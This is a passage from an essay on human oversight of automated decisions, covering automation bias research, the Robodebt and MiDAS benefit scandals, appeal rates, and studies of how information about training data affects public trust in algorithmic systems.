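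The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers the Council's changes to pseudonymised data, access requests, breach reporting and AI training. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers mostly the same topics. Neither mentions Article 22, but short summaries often omit changes, so this is only weak evidence that the Council left the article alone and the February deletion survived. The present article stays in force for now. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which it will negotiate with the Council.

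Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed these duties along with those of Article 10. Article 14 does not give the person affected a right to have somebody reconsider their case.

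In 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely". A manager who approves a list of dismissals without looking into the cases might satisfy the wording, but her review would give the workers very little protection.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that their involvement be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. According to Solove and Matsumi's account of his findings, people defer to automated systems, overlook their errors, and often make the result less accurate when they depart from the advice. Green also thinks legislators have conflicting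 aims, since they adopt algorithms for consistency and then add people for flexibility, without saying when each should take priority.

Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems easier to adopt. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public accepts or rejects the plan.

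Warnings do not seem to help much. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required that judges who see the risk score also see a statement of its limitations. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested those warnings in an experiment, and Solove and Matsumi report that the warnings had "no significant effect" on participants' decisions.

Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. One group had sound advice on every case, while the other had advice containing deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second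 73, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points. The study was small and involved no real patients, which might have made the doctors less careful, but Article 14 would probably count them as competent overseers.

Whether review is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer does to correct decisions as well as to wrong ones. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer overturns a share c of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is

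e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

so review reduces errors only if ce is greater than (1 − e)f. For a reviewer who catches half of the wrong decisions, the limits are:

| System's error rate | Share of right decisions she can overturn before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

When all errors count equally, a more accurate system leaves less room for a reviewer's own mistakes. At a threshold of 0.05, the invented clinic's system renewed 755 of 1,000 requests, five of them dangerously. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, a doctor who caught half of those five would do more harm than good by wrongly referring three of the 750 safe renewals. If a dangerous renewal is 19 times as bad as a wrong referral, she could wrongly refer 47 and still do more good than harm. Reviewing renewals therefore makes sense at the clinic even when it lowers overall accuracy.

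The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

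| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |

People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and it did worst where the AI already outperformed people. People could apparently tell when to overrule a system weaker than they were, but not when to trust a stronger one. Showing them explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference. Results varied a lot between experiments, and the models tested are now old. Newer models outperform people at more tasks, so on this evidence a loss from combining them with people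 is more likely.

So a clinic that keeps doctors in the process to raise average accuracy may be disappointed as its system improves. But review has purposes that average accuracy on test cases doesn't fully measure. In these experiments, a rare and disastrous mistake counts the same as any other wrong answer. The reviewers also usually have much the same information as the AI, whereas a doctor who phones the patient or an official who reads an appeal learns something that the system didn't have. The person affected often has the one fact that matters, so the value of review depends a good deal on whether the institution lets them supply it, and what happens if they can't.

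### Robodebt

Two benefit schemes illustrate this. In both, people wrote the rules instead of training a model, so there were no training examples to inspect. The faulty data was the information the programs used to decide each case.

Australia pays many benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office has annual earnings, reported by employers. From 2015 the welfare agency Centrelink used these records to look for people it had overpaid, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt:

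1. A program compared the employer's annual figure with the earnings that the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If they differed, a letter asked the person to confirm or correct the figure, usually online.
3. If the person did not reply or could not supply payslips, the program divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the job, often the whole year.
4. It recalculated the benefit from these averages and demanded the difference.

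Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 (the real rules are more complicated). She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500. But the program averages her income over the year and treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, which reduces her calculated benefit by $400 each time. It then bills her for $5,200 that she doesn't owe.

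The data had the same kind of fault as in the American cost predictor. The employer's figure was accurate, but it was a reliable proxy for fortnightly income only for people with steady earnings, which people on benefits often don't have.

That fault did not have to lead to a debt. For years, officials had treated the discrepancies as a reason to investigate, often by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt that work passed to recipients, who might have to find payslips from a job five years earlier at a firm that had since closed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters left out the telephone number of the team handling the reviews. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never saw them were treated as having failed to disprove the debt.

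Many people who appealed won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such cases, ruled that an average alone did not prove a debt. The government neither challenged his rulings in court nor stopped averaging. Tribunal decisions at that level were not published and did not bind the agency in other cases, so each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, went to the Federal Court, the agency recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule. The government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

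Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts from averaged income would not be lawful without a change in legislation. Having an official review each calculation might have stopped the oddest debts, but an official who had to accept the average whenever payslips were missing would have reached the same result as the program.

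### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared workers' claims with employers' records and, unlike Australia's system, could also find people guilty of fraud. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the worker a questionnaire, including a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The worker had ten days to answer. If the worker did not answer, or the program classed the answers as unsatisfactory, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

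Averaging was again part of the problem. The program could spread an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so a worker who earned all her wages before losing her job could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. But even perfect weekly records would not have justified a finding of fraud, because fraud requires intent, which income records don't show. A discrepancy in earnings is equally consistent with a misunderstanding or an employer's mistake.

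Inadequate notice was a separate problem. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, sometimes years before. These people often learned of the finding only when the money disappeared, after the time to appeal had run out. Those who did see the notice could struggle to understand what they were accused of.

The state later reviewed its own findings, and the results are unusually direct evidence about human involvement:

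| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| With some involvement by staff | 31,206 | 44% |

Human involvement seems to have helped a great deal, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, for example if staff handled the more suspicious claims. Even with human involvement, nearly half of the accusations were wrong. An employee has little basis for questioning the program's conclusion when the file is already marked as suspected fraud and contains the averaged earnings but no reply from the worker.

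In 2015, the agency stopped relying on a computer program alone to make fraud findings. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Who appeals

An appeal corrects only the mistakes that somebody contests, and most people don't contest them. KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that private Medicare insurers refused 3.4 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 10 per cent of the refusals, and 83 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals reversed about 8 per cent of all refusals. If the refusals nobody appealed against were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, uncorrected mistakes would outnumber corrected ones by more than two to one.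 Software did not necessarily make these refusals, but the arithmetic would be the same if it had.

A low rate of appeals is therefore poor evidence that decisions are good. An institution that wants to learn from appeals has to look for the same mistake in the cases of people who did not complain. Centrelink could have done this in 2017, because the tribunal's objection applied to every debt calculated by averaging income, not just the few it reviewed.

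Another problem for the clinic is that appeals reveal only one of its two kinds of error. A patient whom the system needlessly refers to a doctor knows she has no tablets and can object. A patient who receives a renewal she should not have had gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to appeal until the drug harms her. The clinic therefore has to look for dangerous renewals itself.

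## What makes people trust an automated decision

A patient who asks a clinic for a prescription refill knows almost nothing about how well its automated system handles these requests. She has not seen the system's test results, and she can't tell a dangerous renewal from a safe one. She may accept the decision anyway, or she may insist on a doctor. Hearing that the system learned from good examples might persuade her to accept its decision, even if it doesn't deserve her trust.

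### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. The forecasts predicted, for example, how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

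In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then revise it after receiving advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

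Someone who first estimates 70 kg, is advised 80 kg and settles on 76 kg has moved 60% of the way towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.6. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

These results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may start with a fairly good opinion of an algorithm and lose it quickly once they see it fail. The doctors who check the clinic's first 250 renewals will see all the mistakes they can recognise, while patients will see hardly any. Gradual release may therefore make these doctors lose confidence in a system that is more accurate than they are.

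*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, tries to predict when people will prefer AI to humans. It covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). The researchers propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task needs personalization, meaning attention to their own circumstances. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer can fail the second even when the software is more accurate, because patients feel that a doctor should consider their particular situation.

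To test this, coders rated each decision context on both conditions. The results below are in Cohen's d, which is nearly the same as the Hedges' g used for studies of people working with AI. A positive value means people preferred AI. The figures come from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which repeats the analysis in several ways.

| AI seen as more capable | Personalization seen as necessary | d, without eight outliers | d, dividing high from low at the median rating |
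|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.70 |

These differences are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random person rating the AI would give a higher score than one rating the human about 58 per cent of the time. At −0.43, that falls to 38 per cent. Results also varied within each row. Judging by the spread in the first row, people would still lean towards humans in about a fifth of the contexts that meet both conditions.

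Being more capable doesn't seem to help a system where people want personal attention, since the second row is no better than the third. This limits what better training data could do for the clinic's reputation. A patient who thinks her prescription needs somebody who knows her would still prefer a doctor, even if better examples made the system more capable and she noticed. The evidence for this is only a pattern across studies, though, and medical decisions differ from sales forecasts in many ways besides personalization.

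The pattern may also be out of date. The analysis includes no articles from after 2022, so nearly all the research predates the spread of chatbots. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), finds a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21) across 440 results from 76,142 people. It describes this resistance as quick to change and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

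### Which decisions people would hand over

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans online between April and August 2025 for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each participant read about one of four decisions that depended on a risk assessment, such as whether a borrower would default or a prisoner would reoffend. They then rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to make the assessment, and for an automated system to do so.

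| Decision | Found a human assessment acceptable | Found an automated assessment acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for people was statistically significant in every case except insurance. Participants accepted automation about as often for insurance as for mortgages, but they were much less willing to accept an employee's judgement for insurance. Across the four decisions, acceptance of human assessment varied by 30 percentage points, while acceptance of automation varied by only 15. Some apparent trust in automation may therefore be distrust of the people it would replace.

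Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, found a similar tendency among 55 Colombian students. The students chose between AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest as a guide in 30 situations, and those with less trust in the human guides were more likely to choose AI. This is only tentative evidence because the sample was small and mostly women of about 19.

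Bosri's participants mostly defended human judgement by arguing that people can see what the records leave out. They mentioned immigrants and young adults who are good borrowers without a long credit history, and prisoners who have changed. Some also raised data quality without prompting. One worried that a system trained mostly on middle-aged men might misjudge the health risks of women and younger applicants, which is the problem that Larrazabal and colleagues measured in chest X-rays.

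The survey also asked people to choose between desirable properties that can conflict. When accuracy conflicted with avoiding bias, between 68 and 80 per cent chose options that favoured accuracy. This is weak evidence of indifference to discrimination, because the bias in the example was in favour of brunettes. Participants chose between, for example, a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct and one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. Few people would accept many wrong hiring decisions to prevent unfairness about hair colour, and they might answer differently about race. Some participants also regarded a biased result as inaccurate, so the choice made little sense to them.

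Participants' preferences about training data depended on the type of decision. For hiring, 76 per cent put fairness first, even though this would make it easier for an employee to find out whether a particular person's sensitive records were in the data. For mortgages, 60 per cent preferred to protect those records and accept more bias. A developer could not satisfy both groups with one standard for good data. The sample is not representative of Americans or of people elsewhere, and 12 per cent of participants said they worked in machine learning.

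People who make such decisions for a living also distinguish between them. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2022 to 2024 with staff at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, a large emergency shelter in Canada. A committee there reviews decisions to bar clients for serious misconduct. A bar can last for months, and in winter it can leave someone in life-threatening cold. The researchers built the committee a tool that shows a client's records on one page but makes no recommendations.

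The staff liked the tool and valued records as a check on each other's impressions, but they did not want data to determine whether someone was barred. Their practical complaints were that colleagues recorded bad behaviour more often than good and used words like "belligerent" without describing what had happened. One entry gave harm to staff as the reason for a bar, but the notes described only an attempt. Better forms and training might fix much of this.

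Other gaps in the data would be harder to fill. In one incident, a woman handed a man a knife and he stabbed another client. To judge him fairly, the committee wanted to know what hold she had over him and what might have happened to him if he had refused, which nobody could expect a database to contain.

In the same interviews, staff were willing to let software alone sort clients into programmes, using records such as check-in histories. It could, for instance, send a newcomer to the team that tries to find housing within 21 days. A mistake there is less serious, and a count of nights in the shelter needs less interpretation than a colleague's account of a fight. Masrani and colleagues leave open whether better data would make staff more willing to automate barring decisions, or whether these would always need human judgement. Security staff were more willing to follow the records than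 housing staff. The study involved one shelter and only seven interviews after the tool came into use, so it cannot show how common these views are.

### What people do with information about data

To find out whether information about data affects trust, researchers have to vary that information and keep the rest of the decision the same. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) did this with written scenarios. The scenarios varied in seven features, including the information about data, whether the decision concerned a prison sentence or a meal plan, whether an AI decided alone or advised a person, and whether anyone could understand the model's reasoning. Each feature had two options, which gave 128 versions. Each of 320 people rated two, so every version received five ratings.

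One feature was a promise of information about the source and amount of the training data, the amount of test data, and how accurate the model had been. On a scale from 1 to 4, average trustworthiness was 2.4 with this promise and 2.0 without it. No other feature had as large an effect on trustworthiness, though the effects of the stakes and of an understandable model were only slightly smaller. Whether the AI decided alone or only advised made no significant difference (2.2 against 2.3).

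The experiment cannot establish that people care more about training data than about who decides. The promise covered both training and testing, so participants may have cared only about the accuracy figure. Someone who thinks trust should rest on tests could explain the result as well as someone who thinks it should rest on data.

Participants who did not get the promise read that no such information would be made available. One commented, "It makes me think they are hiding something." Openness may have raised trust, or this refusal may have lowered it. A third group that read nothing about the subject would have helped to separate the two effects.

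One of the four items on the trustworthiness scale was about whether the decision-maker needed more information on how the model had been trained and tested, so the promise was bound to raise the score somewhat. That can't be the whole explanation, because a separate scale of how much people liked and felt confident in the process had no such item, and its score also rose, from 1.9 to 2.4. Nobody saw any data, so the promise alone had this effect, though the average rating still stayed just below the middle of the scale.

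In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) told 430 participants that a system called Emotion Reader, which was fictional, had learned to recognise facial expressions from nearly 10,000 images labelled by volunteers. Half the participants saw a sample in which every happy or sad face was labelled correctly, and the other half saw one in which half the labels were wrong. Participants then rated how credible the training data was. Next, some saw the system classify two Black and two White faces, getting either all four right or only the White faces right. The rest saw no results.

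Good labels raised the data's perceived credibility by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of credibility went with a 0.63-point increase in willingness to rely on the system, one measure of trust. The researchers therefore estimated that good labels, by making the data more credible, raised this willingness by 3.15 × 0.63, or about 2 points. They randomly assigned who saw good labels, but they could not assign how credible each person found the data. The link between credibility and trust is therefore a correlation, and it may exist partly because trusting people rate everything highly.

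The next table gives the same kind of estimate, in points on the seven-point scale, for participants who had watched a crowd worker label the data. (Other participants labelled some faces themselves, which made no significant difference.)

| Results that participants saw | Belief in the system's competence | Emotional attachment to it | Willingness to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.35 | +1.60 | +2.32 |
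| All four faces right | +0.66 | +1.29 | +1.78 |
| Only White faces right | +0.04 | +1.08 | +1.39 |

Good labels affected people most when they knew nothing about the system's performance. The labels mattered less, as they should, once people had seen the system do well. After seeing it fail on both Black faces, people rated its competence at around 3.6 whether or not they found the data credible.

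But those who had seen good labels were still more willing to use its judgements, by about 1.4 points. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have dismissed two errors as a one-off, or thought the training data a better guide than four examples. Both views would be easier to defend if the errors had been scattered, but the system had failed on every Black face it was shown. The researchers recognise that people may rely too much on such a system, but they also recommend showing samples of labelled data to calibrate trust, that is, to match it to what a system can do.

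The experiment does not show that people were reacting to racial bias as such. The biased system was wrong on half the faces and the unbiased one was never wrong, so the difference in accuracy could explain much of the fall in perceived competence. To separate the effect of bias from that of accuracy, the researchers would have needed a system that made as many mistakes as the biased one, spread evenly over both groups.

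The bad labels were also far worse than most that people would meet in practice. Half of them were wrong, which nobody could miss. In the widely used test sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 12 images would contain no errors about two-thirds of the time, and a company could always pick one without errors. A sample of labels from the American cost predictor would have looked perfect, because every patient's cost was right.

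People are worse at noticing what a data set lacks. Chen and Sundar cite an earlier study in which users could not tell racially unbalanced training data from balanced data. They also cite Anik and Bunt, who found that telling people the demographic make-up of the training data helped them identify bias. So a few percentages may be more useful to a patient than a page of examples. Somebody still has to know which percentages to publish, and the public medical image collections that did not record patients' sex could not have provided a breakdown by sex.

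### Stated trust and actual use

Each of these experiments measured what people said. Even Chen and Sundar's measure of "behavioural trust" consisted of three questions about whether participants would take the system's advice. People's actions can show more or less trust than their answers do. In the *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis, AI compared more favourably with humans when researchers asked about attitudes than when they observed behaviour. Someone who acts on an algorithm's advice has to accept the result, unlike someone who only agrees that the algorithm is probably accurate.

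The same gap seems to appear within Chen and Sundar's sample. Participants gave the system an average of 4.5 out of 7 for competence but only 3.1 for willingness to rely on it. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the competence score came from negatively worded statements, so somebody who did not agree with a criticism of the system counted as trusting it. Still, a person can reasonably think a system is competent and not want it to judge their own face or prescription.

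People with little choice may also rely on a system they don't trust. An applicant who objects to automated hiring, for example, still applies for the job. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance was originally about operators, who could often switch a machine off, an option that people subject to a delegated decision usually don't have.

How researchers ask the question also affects the answers they get. Bosri's participants rated a person and a machine side by side, which invites comparison, and clearly preferred the person for most decisions. Ashoori and Weisz showed people one arrangement at a time and found almost no difference between an AI deciding alone and a person deciding with AI advice. The experiments do not conflict, though they could be reported as opposite findings, because both of Ashoori and Weisz's arrangements involved AI.

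### The risk in a data-quality label

Suppose a regulator or an industry body offered a label for systems trained on verified data, and the clinic put it on its website. Chen and Sundar's results suggest that the label would most influence people who hadn't seen how the system's decisions turned out. Most of the clinic's patients would be among them, since they rarely find out whether a renewal was right.

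How much trust the label deserves depends on how often unsafe systems would qualify for it. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a labelled system is safe = odds before the label × (share of safe systems that qualify / share of unsafe systems that qualify)

Suppose four in five renewal systems are safe, so the odds are 4 to 1, and 90 per cent of the safe ones qualify. If most unsafe systems have badly labelled records, perhaps only 20 per cent of them qualify. The odds then rise to 18 to 1, and a patient who sees the label can be 95 per cent confident that the system is safe. But if unsafe systems mostly fail for other reasons, such as a proxy label, missing patients or a badly chosen threshold, 80 per cent of them might qualify. The odds then rise only to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent, hardly better than before. The label would look the same to the patient in both cases. (All these figures are invented.)

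In some settings, checks on data do track performance. In their review of AI in vehicles, machinery and similar equipment, Gopinath and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added noise to shared sensor data. A score based on data quality fell as the system's prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. A label based on such a score would warn people about noisy sensors but not misplaced ones, because the score measured noise.

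There is very little evidence about how people who operate automated systems respond to information about data quality. Experts might use a label more carefully than patients do, and the engineers interviewed in 2026 cared where their data came from. The 27 studies in the review do not show that data quality alone determines trust, mainly because they did not investigate it. They measured errors, alarms and computed scores. Only one study included a message, in ordinary language, to inform an operator that the system's input was unlike its training examples, and the researchers did not test how the operator interpreted it.
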